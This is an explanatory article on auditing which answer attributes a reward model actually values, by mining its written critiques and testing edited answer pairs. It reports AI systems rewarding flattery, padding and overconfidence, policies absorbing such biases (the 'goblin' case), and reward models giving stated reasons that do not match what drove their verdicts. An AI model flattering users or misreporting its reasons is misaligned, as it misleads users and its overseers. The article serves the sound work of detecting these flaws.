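# Finding out what a reward model values from the critiques it writes

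## Reward models, their critiques, and what it means for one to value something

A reward model is a neural network that scores the answers of another neural network, usually a large language model like those behind ChatGPT and other chatbots. During training, developers adjust the second network so that its answers get higher scores. They need a reward model because no program can check whether a condolence letter or travel advice is good, and people cannot read everything the second network writes in training.

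Some reward models return only a score, while others first write a critique, which is an assessment in plain language. The reasons in the critiques may not be the ones that determine the scores, even though a developer who collects thousands of critiques has what looks like a record of the model's preferences. Knowing its actual preferences matters because a chatbot trained with a reward model that favours long, flattering or overconfident answers tends to write them.

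### From preference pairs to a score

The raw material is the preference pair: one prompt, two answers, and a label for the answer that an annotator preferred. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, gives the usual reason for asking people to compare, which is that comparisons are often easier and more reliable than marks. To get from comparisons to scores, most developers use a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If the model gives answer A the score $r_A$ and answer B the score $r_B$, the probability that A beats B is the logistic function of the difference:

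$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Two answers with equal scores each have a predicted 50 percent chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73 percent, and a three-point lead raises it to 95 percent. Training minimises the loss $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{preferred}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$ over all the pairs. The loss is 0.31 when the answer the annotator preferred leads by one point, and 1.31 when the other answer does.

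The formula uses only the difference between the two answers' scores. Adding ten points to every answer to a given prompt changes no probabilities, so a score of 4.2 means nothing on its own, and a model's preferences show up only when two answers to the same prompt get different scores. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that many different reward functions explain the same preference data, so a spurious feature can be indistinguishable from a relevant one. If annotators chose the more thorough answers, and these were mostly the longer ones, a model that counts words will fit the labels almost as well as a model that recognises thoroughness.

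### How a flaw in the score becomes a habit

The language model in training (the "policy") generates answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the policy toward answers that scored well. A penalty, weighted by a number $\beta$, keeps the policy from drifting too far from where it started. Lamparth and colleagues give the known solution to this optimization problem. The ideal policy's probability for each answer is the original probability times $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the answer's score, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

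Small flaws matter because of that exponential. If two answers were equally likely at the start and differ only in an attribute worth 0.05 points to the reward model, the Bradley–Terry formula gives a preference of 51 to 49, which hardly anyone would notice. But with $\beta = 0.02$, the value in one experiment in *Reward Bias Substitution*, the ideal policy produces the favoured answer $e^{2.5}$, or about twelve, times as often as the other. Real training runs stop short of the ideal and often rescale the scores, so the actual ratio may not be twelve, but the favoured answer still becomes more common than the other.

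Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 percent after OpenAI launched GPT-5.1. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. In 76.2 percent of the datasets OpenAI audited, this reward tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" above answers to the same problem without them. The audit compared different answers, so it does not fully separate the effect of the word from that of the playful style around it. The Nerdy setting produced 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its mentions of "goblin". Yet during training, mentions of the creatures increased at nearly the same relative rate in samples without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI thinks later training on the model's own outputs helped spread the habit. Nobody had intended the reward to favour these words, and staff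 discovered the preference only by working back from the model's behaviour.

Inferring a reward model's values from the behavior of the policy it trained can mislead. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), a technical report from the chip maker Nvidia, describes responses that grew rapidly longer during training. Most of the growth was in the policy's private reasoning, which the reward model did not receive, so a preference for long answers could not have directly caused it.

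### Scalar models, generative models and judges

A scalar reward model outputs a number and no text. Developers build one by replacing a language model's next-word prediction layer with a layer that returns a single value. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) presents eight such models, trained on 26 million preference pairs with the Bradley–Terry objective alone. The largest has 8 billion parameters.

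A generative reward model writes a critique and then gives a score or picks a winner. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes Nvidia's version, which reads a conversation and two candidate answers and reasons through the strengths and weaknesses of each before scoring them. In *Nemotron 3 Nano*, each answer gets a helpfulness score from 1 to 5 and the pair gets a ranking score from 1 to 6. Developers can also supply written principles. The version in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) judges the pair on every principle and then overall, and only the overall scores serve as reward. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) instead uses the mean of the scores on each rubric (a written list of grading criteria). This matters to someone reading the critiques because an overall score can weigh the principles in any way, and the text may not show how, whereas a mean fixes the weights in advance. DeepSeek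 has dropped scalar models for tasks that are hard to verify; in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the model in training also acts as the generative reward model.

An LLM judge is a general language model prompted to evaluate answers. It need not have been trained on preferences. *EnGRICH* (2026), which studies a generative reward model that learns from human critiques, used OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as an outside judge of critique quality. Surveys such as Wu's *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) and Liu, Xu and colleagues' *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) tend to classify LLM judges as generative reward models, and the two do produce similar-looking outputs.

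Much of the evidence on what critiques reveal comes from prompted judges, and it may not apply to trained reward models, because preference training can change both the verdicts and the reasons. *Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024) compares a prompted judge with reward models trained from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model. In one example, the user asks for two animal species that live in the ocean. One answer is "Dolphin and shark." The other is a sentence naming sharks, whales and dolphins. The judge's critique praised the second as more comprehensive, while the trained model chose the first because the user had asked for two.

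Rewarding a model only for correct verdicts can make its stated reasons worse. In *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used such a reward to further train a generative reward model that had learned from worked examples. Its verdicts improved from 72.8 to 74.9 percent correct, but its judgments on individual criteria, checked against references drawn from human feedback, got worse, from 58.6 to 54.3 percent. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that 44 percent of a trained 7-billion-parameter reward model's correct verdicts came with a flawed critique, compared with 26 percent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 34 percent for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both general models. These models differ in size as well as training, so the comparison is weaker evidence than the before-and-after result.

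Preference-trained and off-the-shelf scorers also produce different policies. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), when the scorers gave only an answer, policies trained against the preference-trained scorer peaked at 961 on an Elo-style quality rating, while those trained against an off-the-shelf scorer of the same size peaked at 476. When the scorers reasoned first, policies trained against the preference-trained scorer were ahead at their peak but fell behind late in the run. A finding about an off-the-shelf judge is therefore best treated as a hypothesis about trained reward models until it is tested on them.

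### Who wrote the critique, and when

In a generative reward model the critique normally comes before the score. The model writes a critique $c$ after reading the prompt $x$ and the two answers, and then gives a verdict $v$ with all of that still in view:

$$P(c, v \mid x, A, B) = P(c \mid x, A, B)\; P(v \mid x, A, B, c)$$

The last factor contains $c$, so the critique can influence the verdict. It also contains A and B, so the verdict can depend directly on the answers, regardless of the critique. Chen and colleagues describe the resulting failure, in which the model picks a winner from superficial cues such as length or style and writes judgments to match. Critique-out-Loud reward models also write the critique first, then produce a number from a separate output layer.

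A model can instead give its verdict first and explain it afterwards. The explanation then cannot have affected the verdict, though it may still accurately describe what did. Training can blur the distinction between these two orders. In a technique that Mahan and colleagues call post-rationalization, a model receives the correct verdict as a hint and writes a critique that leads up to it. The reward model then learns from these critiques, each placed before its verdict. In use, the reward model writes its critique first, but it learned to do so from critiques written by a model that had been given the verdict.

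Scalar models output scores without text, so a written explanation of their scores has to come from another model. One way to get it is to show a language model the two answers and their scores and ask for the reasons. The explanation then depends on the scalar model only through those scores. Suppose one scalar model counts words, another detects factual errors, and both happen to give this pair the same scores. The language model would receive the same input in both cases and have no basis for telling the two scalar models apart.

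When a reward model produces both a critique and a score, in either order, the same parameters lie behind both, so a change in what drives the score has at least some chance of showing in the critique. The critique can still be false. Commentary by a second model lacks this link, so it does not count as the reward model's own account of its scoring and is useful mainly as a source of guesses to test.

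### Valuing as an operative criterion

A reward model values an attribute of answers, in a testable sense, if changing that attribute, with all else held fixed, changes the score. Such an attribute is called an operative criterion. Its effect is the average of $r(x, y^+) - r(x, y^-)$ over many prompts $x$, where $y^+$ and $y^-$ are versions of the same answer with and without the attribute. For a model that only compares answers, the effect is the change in the probability of winning. This definition doesn't require inner experience, so a short script that scored answers by counting their words would value length.

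A stated criterion is an attribute that a critique cites as a reason for the verdict, not just one it mentions. In the ocean example, depth was not a stated criterion. The trained model's critique criticized "Dolphin and shark." for lacking depth, but the model still chose that answer, and the reason it gave was that the answer did what the user asked.

A reward model's stated criterion can differ from its operative one even when its verdict is right. Wang and colleagues show a model comparing two accounts of the causes of the French Revolution. It declares both factually correct and picks the first for its better structure. The human critique also picks the first, but because the second contains historical errors. The model's critique alone doesn't show whether structure determined its verdict, or whether it responded to the errors or to something else, such as the list of causes, but wrote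 about structure. To find out, someone would have to correct the errors, leave the structure unchanged and run the comparison again.

The definition's condition "all else held fixed" is an ideal, since it is hard to lengthen an answer without adding content or changing its tone. The effect also depends on which answers are used. Lamparth and colleagues make this point about a related, correlational measure of how much a score relies on a feature. They note that the measure describes the reward model together with a particular set of answers, and that another set gives different numbers. "This model values length" therefore means that it values length on answers like the ones used.

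### Length, sycophancy and hedging

Three attributes come up again and again in work on reward models. Each is sometimes exactly what a good answer needs.

Length preference is a tendency to score an answer higher for being longer when the extra words carry no extra information:

- "The train leaves at 9:40."
- "The train you are asking about leaves at 9:40, so 9:40 is when it will leave."

A traveller on a station platform wants a short answer, but a student stuck on a proof may want every step spelled out. In the student's case, a higher score for the longer answer probably rewards clarity. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) therefore requires only that length make no difference to a reward model's score when answers are equally correct. Some newer models fail this standard by penalising long answers rather than favouring them.

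Sycophancy is a tendency to score an answer higher because it agrees with the user or flatters them, whether or not the agreement is deserved. Suppose the user has just written that Sydney is the capital of Australia:

- "You're right, the capital is Sydney."
- "The capital is Canberra; Sydney is the largest city."

If the user had written Canberra, agreeing would have been correct. When no fact is at stake, the purpose of a response can be to take the user's side, though people and models may disagree about what is kind. Wang and colleagues give the example of a message to a friend who has lost a job. The reward model preferred the more upbeat of two drafts because it would lift the friend's spirits, but the human critic called its cheerfulness toxic positivity.

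Hedging is wording that expresses uncertainty. Its opposite, overconfidence, is stating a claim with more certainty than the speaker's accuracy warrants. Fein and colleagues test for it with two templates, here filled in with a date:

- "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is 1912."
- "The answer is 1912."

Which line deserves the higher score depends on whether 1912 is right. They propose ranking direct correct answers first, then hedged correct ones, then hedged wrong ones, and direct wrong ones last. All five reward models they tested scored direct wrong answers significantly higher than hedged wrong ones. Developers sometimes train for caution separately. *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, for example, describes rewarding a model for declining to answer when it is uncertain.

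The three attributes are also linked. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model using a Skywork-Reward-V2 model to score its answers, and subtracted points for every token, the word fragments that language models write in. Answers became shorter, as intended, but also more confident. Accuracy fell on open-ended factual questions and held steady on a multiple-choice test. Without the penalty, neither confidence nor accuracy changed, so the penalty was responsible. A developer who measured only length would have missed these side effects.

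## How a pile of critiques is turned into a list of preferences

Each critique explains one verdict. To find out what a reward model prefers in general, a developer can collect a thousand or more critiques, split them into separate claims, and tally which attributes the model cites, for which answers, and whether those answers won. This produces a list of stated criteria, ranked by how often they appear and how strongly they are associated with winning. Researchers have published most parts of this procedure separately, usually for other purposes.

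### Collecting the critiques

The choice of answer pairs limits what the critiques can reveal. If the two answers in every pair are equally long, the model has no reason to cite length. If the longer answer is always the friendlier one, counting can't separate the two attributes. So the answers should differ in many attributes, and in different combinations from pair to pair. It also helps to record measurable properties of each answer at this point, such as word count, headings and hedging phrases, because later steps compare these with the critiques.

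Surface features can strongly predict the labels in ready-made preference data. *UNMASK* (2026) presents a program that searches for such features and applies it to the human preference benchmark RewardBench 2, with no reward model involved. In the safety subset, apologetic refusals had an odds ratio of 161, meaning that the odds of one label were 161 times as high for answers with such a refusal as for answers without. In the factuality subset, the predictive feature was markdown headers. A reward model that merely agrees with these labels will seem to favour the same features, so a preference found on one dataset needs checking on another.

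Each pair should go to the model twice, with the order of the answers reversed the second time, because some models tend to favour whichever answer comes first or second. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, ran seven prompted judges in both orders and counted an item as passed only if the judge picked the better answer both times. On items that at least one judge had failed, the best and worst judges were 71 percentage points apart. The full set was much easier, and most judges scored above 90 percent on most of the study's measures.

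The prompt can affect which criteria the critiques mention. *EnGRICH* asks its reward model for the important strengths and weaknesses of both answers and names no criteria. For a separate judge, it uses a prompt from the Arena-Hard benchmark, which tells the judge to consider whether answers are helpful, relevant and concise, and then how creative they are. Critiques written under the Arena-Hard prompt are likely to mention conciseness because the instructions do, so a count of those mentions would partly measure how closely the judge follows instructions. A neutral prompt avoids this problem, but some of Nvidia's reward models normally receive written principles as part of their input, and removing the principles may change their verdicts as well as their reasons. Running both prompts on the same pairs shows how much of the final list depends on the wording.

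### Splitting critiques into claims

A critique often packs several judgments into one sentence, so the next step is to break it into atomic claims, each of which makes one point. Take the invented sentence "Answer A covers both exceptions but runs long, and B is easier to follow":

| Claim | Attribute | Direction | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers both exceptions | Completeness | For | A |
| Runs long | Length | Against | A |
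| Easier to follow | Clarity | For | B |

The direction is needed to tell a complaint about length from praise for it, and the answer is needed to relate the claim to the verdict.

Another language model usually splits the critiques into claims, and its instructions matter a lot. EnGRICH's extraction prompt was written for comparing model critiques with human ones, but it works well here too. The extractor is given only the critique. It must record which answer each claim is about, whether the claim is positive or negative, and any qualifications. It must keep vague praise and unsupported assertions, and it may not infer a reason from the verdict. Each claim comes with a verbatim excerpt from the critique, so a text search can catch claims the extractor made up.

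Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, use nearly opposite rules. Their MetaJudge framework turns human annotators' feedback into checklists of specific faults and compares a model's reasons with them. The prompt that splits the feedback keeps only concrete problems backed by evidence and discards neutral or vague remarks, such as one annotator's comment that a response was "less subjective". These rules suit a checklist but not mining, because a model that favours polish or length may show it in the vague praise they discard. When evaluating models, they also require a fixed number of reasons, such as five. In mining, such a quota would add filler to the list, because a model could mention an attribute only to reach the required number.

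### Merging claims into attributes

The claims may now contain hundreds of phrases for perhaps thirty attributes. Two common ways to group the claims are thematic coding and clustering. In thematic coding, researchers read a sample, draw up labels and apply them to all the claims. In clustering, software converts each claim into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and groups claims whose embeddings are close together.

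Que, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge for Reliable and Explainable Offline Evaluation in Top-K Recommendation*, prompted a judge to decide whether a recommended product suits a shopper and give a one-sentence reason. They embedded the reasons and clustered those for acceptances and rejections separately. On a clothing dataset, the acceptances formed three clusters and the rejections two. In one rejection cluster, which was easy to interpret, the candidate jacket was for men and the shopper had bought only women's jackets. The acceptance clusters were less distinct, and the central examples of two of them included "packable" jackets. Separate clustering shows in readable form how the judge justifies each verdict. However, it doesn't show whether products are more often accepted when the judge cites a given attribute, because that requires using the same attribute labels for acceptances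 and rejections.

Language models can form the groups themselves, with some errors. *Evaluating Human and LLM-Generated Thematic Analysis in HRI for Vulnerable Populations* (2026) compares a human's grouping of remarks about robots with a language model's. The groupings agreed well above chance, but the model split the human theme "power dynamics" across three of its own themes. The experts in *Large Language Models in Thematic Analysis* (2025) rated the model's themes as strong overall but sometimes fragmented, and suggested merging those that overlapped. Fragmentation can distort a ranking of preferences, because an attribute cited in 30 percent of critiques could become three entries at 10 percent each and rank below a less common attribute that was not split.

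The model that labels the claims can also introduce errors. *NomicLaw* (2025), a study of language models that propose and vote on laws, had two models code the written justifications and compared their codes with human ones. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.82 to 0.84 for explanations of votes but only 0.61 to 0.71 for the models' reasoning. An average like this can hide poor agreement on one attribute. If a hand-coded sample shows that the extractor misses half of all complaints about length, a measured rate of 9 percent means the true rate is about 18 percent. A developer needs to check the extractor on each attribute, preferably with a second extractor from a different model family.

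Vague words are harder to deal with, because the extractor can copy "clear" accurately without showing what the critic meant by it. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 compare pairs of answers to 25 questions in dietetics and 25 in mental health. Ten dietitians and ten psychologists did the same, and everyone explained their choices. The researchers then coded the explanations by hand. Detail and comprehensiveness were the most common themes in GPT-4's explanations. GPT-4 often used "clear" to mean detailed, whereas the experts tended to mean short, plain and well organised. A list that included only "values clarity" would have hidden GPT-4's preference for detail, which usually makes answers longer.

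The questionnaire may partly explain why that theme was frequent. It asked which response was "more comprehensive", a question filed under clarity, and GPT-4's explanations of its answers to such specific questions were coded along with those of its overall choices. GPT-4 is also an old judge by now, but the problem with the word isn't specific to it. One remedy is to compare the vague claims with the properties recorded at the start. If the answers that a model calls clear are on average 80 words longer than their rivals, or nearly always have headings, "clear" should not be listed as a separate preference until someone has looked into it.

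### Mention rate, direction and lift

Three numbers summarise each attribute. Its mention rate is the share of critiques that cite it as a reason, and a critique that makes the point twice counts once. Its direction of mention is the share of its claims that count in favour of the answer concerned. Lift relates the claims to the verdicts:

$$\text{lift}(a) = \frac{P(\text{an answer wins} \mid a \text{ is cited in its favour})}{P(\text{an answer wins})}$$

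When each comparison has one winner and no ties, the denominator is one half. Lift then runs from 0, where the favoured answer always loses, to 2, where it always wins. A lift of 1 means that praise for the attribute is unrelated to the result. The same ratio works for criticism, where one would expect a value below 1.

Mention rate and lift can rank the same features differently. A stock phrase such as "provides a good overview" may appear in most critiques, for winners and losers alike, which gives it a high mention rate and a lift near 1. A serious factual error may be rare in the data but decisive whenever it occurs, so ranking by mention rate alone would put the stock phrase above it. One simple test for stock phrases is to give the model two identical answers. Any difference it describes must come from its writing habits, since the answers are the same.

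### An invented example with 1,000 critiques

As a made-up example, suppose a developer runs 500 answer pairs through a generative reward model in both orders and gets 1,000 critiques. The model cites "thorough" in favour of one answer in 620 critiques, a mention rate of 62 percent. It cites "too long" in 90, a rate of 9 percent, always as a complaint about the longer answer. Yet the longer answer wins 70 percent of the time.

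| "Thorough" in the critique | Critiques | Longer answer wins |
|---|---|---|
| Cited for the longer answer | 560 | 476 (85%) |
| Cited for the shorter answer | 60 | 16 (27%) |
| Not cited | 380 | 208 (55%) |
| All | 1,000 | 700 (70%) |

The answer praised as thorough wins 520 times out of 620, or 84 percent, so the lift is 0.84 / 0.5 = 1.68. But the praise goes mostly to longer answers, which win 70 percent of the time anyway. Among longer answers alone, praise for thoroughness raises the winning rate from 70 to 85 percent, a ratio of only 1.21. Answers criticized as "too long" win 36 times out of 90, or 40 percent, which is somewhat below the usual 50 percent and far below the 70 percent that is normal for longer answers.

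The codebook can change whether the model appears to like or dislike length. Judging by the mention rates alone, the model seems to value thoroughness and mildly dislike length. If "too long" is the only label under length, every claim about length is negative. But if the coder decides that "thorough" is mostly a polite word for long and merges the two labels, there are 710 claims about length, and 87 percent of them are positive.

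The table cannot show whether length itself affects the verdict. A reward model that recognises thoroughness could produce these counts, since longer answers usually cover more. A model that responds to word count could also produce them, if it has learned from human critiques that people call long answers they like "thorough".

The longer answer wins only 55 percent of the time in critiques without "thorough", but this doesn't rule out a model that counts words. Such a model would tend to leave the word out when the two answers were about equally long, and length would hardly help either answer in those pairs. The figure is also imprecise. Two critiques of the same pair are not independent evidence, so the 380 critiques may count as only about 190 pairs, which gives a 95 percent interval of roughly 48 to 62 percent. To test whether the model counts words, a developer would have to pad the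 answers without adding content and score them again.

The developer can use the existing material to test whether the list predicts new verdicts, for example by setting aside 100 of the pairs before drawing up the list. Another language model then gets the list and the two answers from each of these pairs, and predicts the winner. It doesn't see the critique, because that would make the prediction too easy. If a critique calls A more thorough and B confusing, the winner is almost obvious. Always choosing the longer answer would be right about 70 percent of the time, so the list adds information only if the predictions are more accurate than that. Fitting a weight to each attribute is a more exact version of this test, but it still relies on correlations.

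### Reasons that follow the verdict

Lift is informative only if the model would have made the same claims about an answer if it had lost. If the model picks a winner first and then generates praise for it, every attribute it mentions gets a high lift. In the extreme case where critiques only praise the winner, every attribute has a lift of exactly 2, whatever caused the verdicts.

Training can make a reward model's reasons more one-sided. Wang, Liu and colleagues used another language model to tag seven kinds of flaw in the reasons their own generative reward models gave. After training that rewarded only correct verdicts, the share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 18 to 62 percent. Reasons that concerned only format, length or tone also became more common. The researchers suspect that the model often picked the winner first and praised it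 afterwards. The tags don't prove this, but one-sided praise spoils the calculation of lift either way.

Szymanski and colleagues' GPT-4 explanations had this problem by design, because they asked the judge why it had chosen an output in a separate message, after it had given its preference. EnGRICH compares critiques from different models using a short prompt in which the critique comes before the choice but is still described as "a brief summary of your reasoning for the choice". Asking for the strengths and weaknesses of both answers at least gives the model a reason to mention something good about the losing answer.

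Running each pair in both orders provides a check that needs no new data. Sometimes a model picks the first answer both times, so it has chosen each answer once. If it also describes the first answer as more thorough both times, the two claims contradict each other, and at least one must be wrong. The share of such reversals in which an attribute also switches answers is a rough measure of how readily the model attaches that attribute to whichever answer it picks. The measure covers only pairs whose verdict changes with the order, which are probably close calls, so it may overstate the problem for other pairs.

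Some critiques, such as "A is better overall," contain no usable reason and should be excluded from the count. Li and colleagues had an independent model check whether a judge's rationale for a correct verdict named the actual error or criterion, or only restated the verdict. On the hard items, 83 percent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's rationales and 44 percent of Gemini 2.5 Flash's passed this check. If many critiques are excluded, the developer should also report how many remain, because a mention rate calculated from those may not describe the rest.

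### Citing hedging as a fault and penalising it

A stated criterion is one cited in the critiques, and an operative criterion is one that affects the score. Hedging, for example, can be cited as a fault without lowering the score, or it can lower the score without being cited.

Suppose that in 200 of the 1,000 invented critiques, exactly one of the two answers hedges. The hedged answer wins 105 of these comparisons, slightly more than half. It wins only 5 of the 50 in which the critique cites hedging as a fault, but 100 of the 150 in which the critique doesn't mention it. Because the critiques in this example mention hedging mainly when the hedged answer loses, those mentions alone would wrongly suggest that hedged answers almost always lose.

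That total doesn't rule out a penalty on hedging either. Careful answers may hedge more and also contain fewer errors, so their accuracy could offset a real penalty on the wording. A model could also penalise hedging without ever mentioning it, and mining critiques would then miss the preference. Because some hedges are warranted, the extractor should record the exact complaint. "Fails to commit to an answer", "adds needless disclaimers" and "is unsure about a well-known fact" are different complaints, and a single label for hedging would merge them.

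### Audits of trained reward models

A brief search of recent preprints found no audit that pools a trained reward model's own critiques to identify which attributes the model is biased towards. The flaw tags of Wang, Liu and colleagues come from a trained model's own reasons, but they classify ways of arguing, such as one-sided praise, rather than the attributes the model favours. Other published work uses related methods.

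The closest work is *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which studied three scalar reward models that write no critiques and trained a separate language model to explain their scores. This explainer is given a prompt, two answers and which answer scored higher. It proposes short reasons, each citing a behaviour that could be added to or removed from an answer. It was first trained on explanations by GPT-4o. The researchers then tested each reason by having another model add the cited behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and remove it from the higher-scoring one. If both edits moved the score in the expected direction, the reason became an example for the explainer to imitate. Otherwise, it became an example to avoid.

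To get from single explanations to general preferences, they took 100 new answer pairs scored by one of the reward models, RM-Mistral-7B. They embedded the explainer's reasons and clustered them. One language model summarised each cluster, and a stronger one merged the summaries and discarded those tied to particular tasks. This left fifteen preferences, including visible structure such as lists and headings, friendly and validating language, concrete examples, and extra explanation that adds little information.

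The list also contains opposing preferences. RM-Mistral-7B supposedly favours direct answers with minimal commentary, and also answers that add background and broader implications. Both may be true for different prompts. But the list doesn't include how often or when each preference applies, so a developer couldn't use it to predict whether a given answer would score higher or lower if it were longer.

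For biases in particular, the researchers started from 50 pairs and kept a reason only if the reward model had disagreed with the human preference and the reason had passed both edits. After another round of merging, six remained:

- padding that repeats the same content,
- formal, prestigious-sounding language,
- restating the user's own context,
- broadening the scope beyond the question,
- assertive wording,
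- precise statements of uncertainty.

The last two again show that a single label for hedging would be too coarse. On this evidence, the same reward model can favour both "you should expect around 70%" and a version that adds a numerical confidence range.

Some of these findings may repeat suggestions in the prompt behind the explainer's first lessons. That prompt gives examples of shortcuts a reward model might take, including unnecessary length, prestige language and confidence, and three of the six biases closely match them. The editing test gives some protection against false suggestions, since a reason that doesn't change any scores should fail it. But the test can't catch biases that neither the prompt nor the explainer suggested.

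He and colleagues also gave a language model one of the explainer's reasons and the two answers, and asked which answer fitted the reason better. It picked the higher-scoring answer 82 to 92 percent of the time, depending on the reward model and the explainer. Yet only 38 to 48 percent of the reasons passed both edits. Any score change in the right direction counted as a pass, however small, so a reason would pass both by chance a quarter of the time. Many reasons correctly described a difference between the winner and the loser, but not one that reliably moved the score. Lift has the same weakness when used on mined critiques, because it only measures whether a cited attribute and a win go together.

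The reasons that pass can show that a reward model rewards presentation even when the answer is wrong. For example, two answers to the equation 2v − 24 + 26 = 0 were both wrong, since v is −1. One worked through the steps to v = 24, and the other only stated v = 4. RM-Mistral-7B gave the worked answer 4.8 points and the bare one 2.4. The explainer cited the step-by-step presentation as a reason for the higher score, and removing that presentation lowered the worked answer's score by 3.6 points.

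He and colleagues also tested whether knowing the biases helps repair a reward model. They inserted each bias into rejected answers and trained RM-Mistral-7B to keep ranking these below the better ones. Its score on RewardHackBench, a test of resistance to superficial cues, rose from 70.2 to 78.7. Training on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2, so most of the gain didn't depend on the list of biases. The list added about 2.5 points on that test and 4.4 on a second test, JudgeBiasBench. For the Skywork model, it added less than half a point on both.

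Some related methods don't use explanations. *UNMASK* analyses the answers, and *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) builds edited pairs for biases chosen in advance. Simões and Venson (2025), in *Measuring how changes in code readability attributes affect code quality evaluation*, combined edits with coded reasons, but they studied general models rating computer code. Nine language models rated the readability of 12 Java classes from 0 to 100, before and after the researchers removed the comments, replaced meaningful names with obscure ones, or tidied up the structure. Each model repeated each analysis ten times, and the researchers coded its reasons by theme. The scores changed in response to the edits, and the reasons reflected what had been edited.

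This design would suit a reward model's critiques well, because whoever makes the edit knows which attribute an honest critique should mention. But stripping every comment from a program is conspicuous. A slightly warmer tone or thirty extra words might change a score just as reliably and show up much less in the stated reasons.

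## Editing answers to see which attributes move the score

A developer can test whether a stated criterion is also operative by changing that attribute in an answer, leaving everything else alone, and scoring both versions. The two versions form an edited pair. If critiques keep praising brevity but cutting the padding from answers doesn't raise their scores, brevity is not an operative criterion on those answers. Changing only one attribute is difficult, and language models asked to edit text often fail to do it.

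### Bias strength

In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (2026), Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy use the term "bias strength" for the effect that defines an operative criterion, the average difference in score within such pairs:

$$R(A) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[R(x, y_{A=1}) - R(x, y_{A=0})\right]$$

Here $y_{A=1}$ and $y_{A=0}$ are the versions with and without attribute $A$. As an invented example, suppose a developer pads five answers with sentences that repeat what the answer already says:

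| Prompt | Plain | Padded | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train time | 3.0 | 2.6 | −0.4 |
| Substitute for eggs | 1.8 | 2.1 | +0.3 |
| Python error | 4.2 | 5.4 | +1.2 |
| Condolence note | 2.5 | 2.2 | −0.3 |
| Step in a proof | 0.9 | 2.1 | +1.2 |

The five differences add up to 2.0, so the bias strength for padding is 0.4 points. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a lead of 0.4 gives the padded version a 60 percent chance of winning. But five pairs are too few to establish that the model prefers padding, because the 95 percent interval runs from about −0.6 to 1.4, which includes both no preference and a dislike of padding. With 240 pairs and the same spread, the interval would shrink to roughly 0.3 to 0.5.

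Another measure is the share of pairs in which the version with the attribute scores higher, here three out of five. This share ignores the size of each difference, but it can be compared between reward models even when a 0.4-point difference is large for one and small for another.

A generative reward model that only picks the better of two answers needs a different test. The developer can show it the original and edited answers side by side, or compare each with the same third answer and see how often it wins. The second design is closer to normal use, because putting two nearly identical answers side by side makes the edit conspicuous. If the model samples its critique at random, each comparison also needs several runs.

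*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) explains why comparing the average scores of existing long and short answers is misleading, though easier than editing answers. If the negative film reviews in a dataset also contain more typos, comparing them with the positive reviews attributes the effect of the typos to the negative tone. Such a comparison can show a large effect for an attribute the reward model ignores. *RATE* also distinguishes adding an attribute to answers that lack it from removing it from answers that have it, since the two effects can differ. The mined critiques "too long" and "not thorough enough" may therefore need separate tests.

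### An automated search for biases

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy used edited pairs to search for biases that nobody had listed in advance. They tested Skywork-V2-8B, a Skywork-Reward-V2 model built on Llama 3.1 8B. The model ranked first on RewardBench 2 at the time. They counted an attribute as a bias if the reward model preferred it ($R(A) > 0$) and an LLM judge did not ($J(A) < 0.5$). $J(A)$ is the share of pairs in which the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, picked the version with the attribute, with ties counting as half.

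The judge is there to separate faults from merits. A good reward model should have a large bias strength for correctness, and the search is meant to ignore that. Checking a stated criterion needs only the reward model's half of the test.

The researchers wrote 20 topics, such as Python debugging and questions about made-up events, and had language models generate prompts for each. Six open models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, answered the prompts, and the reward model Skywork-V2-8B scored the answers. Another language model then read several scored answers to the same prompt and proposed attributes that might explain the scores. The researchers reversed the scores it saw, so that the answers with the highest real scores looked like the worst, which encouraged it to look for faults in them. They also didn't tell it that they were looking for reward model biases, because it might have repeated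 well-known ones.

An evolutionary search then refined the proposals. In each round, a language model edited answers to add each proposed attribute, and the reward model and the judge evaluated the resulting pairs. The search kept the attributes that best combined a high $R(A)$ with a low $J(A)$, and a language model wrote four variations of each one for the next round. With the same total of 320 attributes, five rounds seemed to work better than three, and three better than one. The researchers ran each configuration only once, so this is weak evidence.

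Seventeen candidates from seven of the topics survived a validation round and a manual check. They included ending a coding answer with "Hope this helps!", claiming to learn continuously from conversations, and adding explanations of technical terms in brackets. In the final test, three models from different companies (GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast) edited answers to new prompts. A candidate passed only if there was significant evidence both that the reward model preferred answers with the attribute and that the judge preferred answers without it. Each result had to hold for the pairs from at least two of the three editors. Ten of the 17 candidates passed.

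### Triple spaces and invented details

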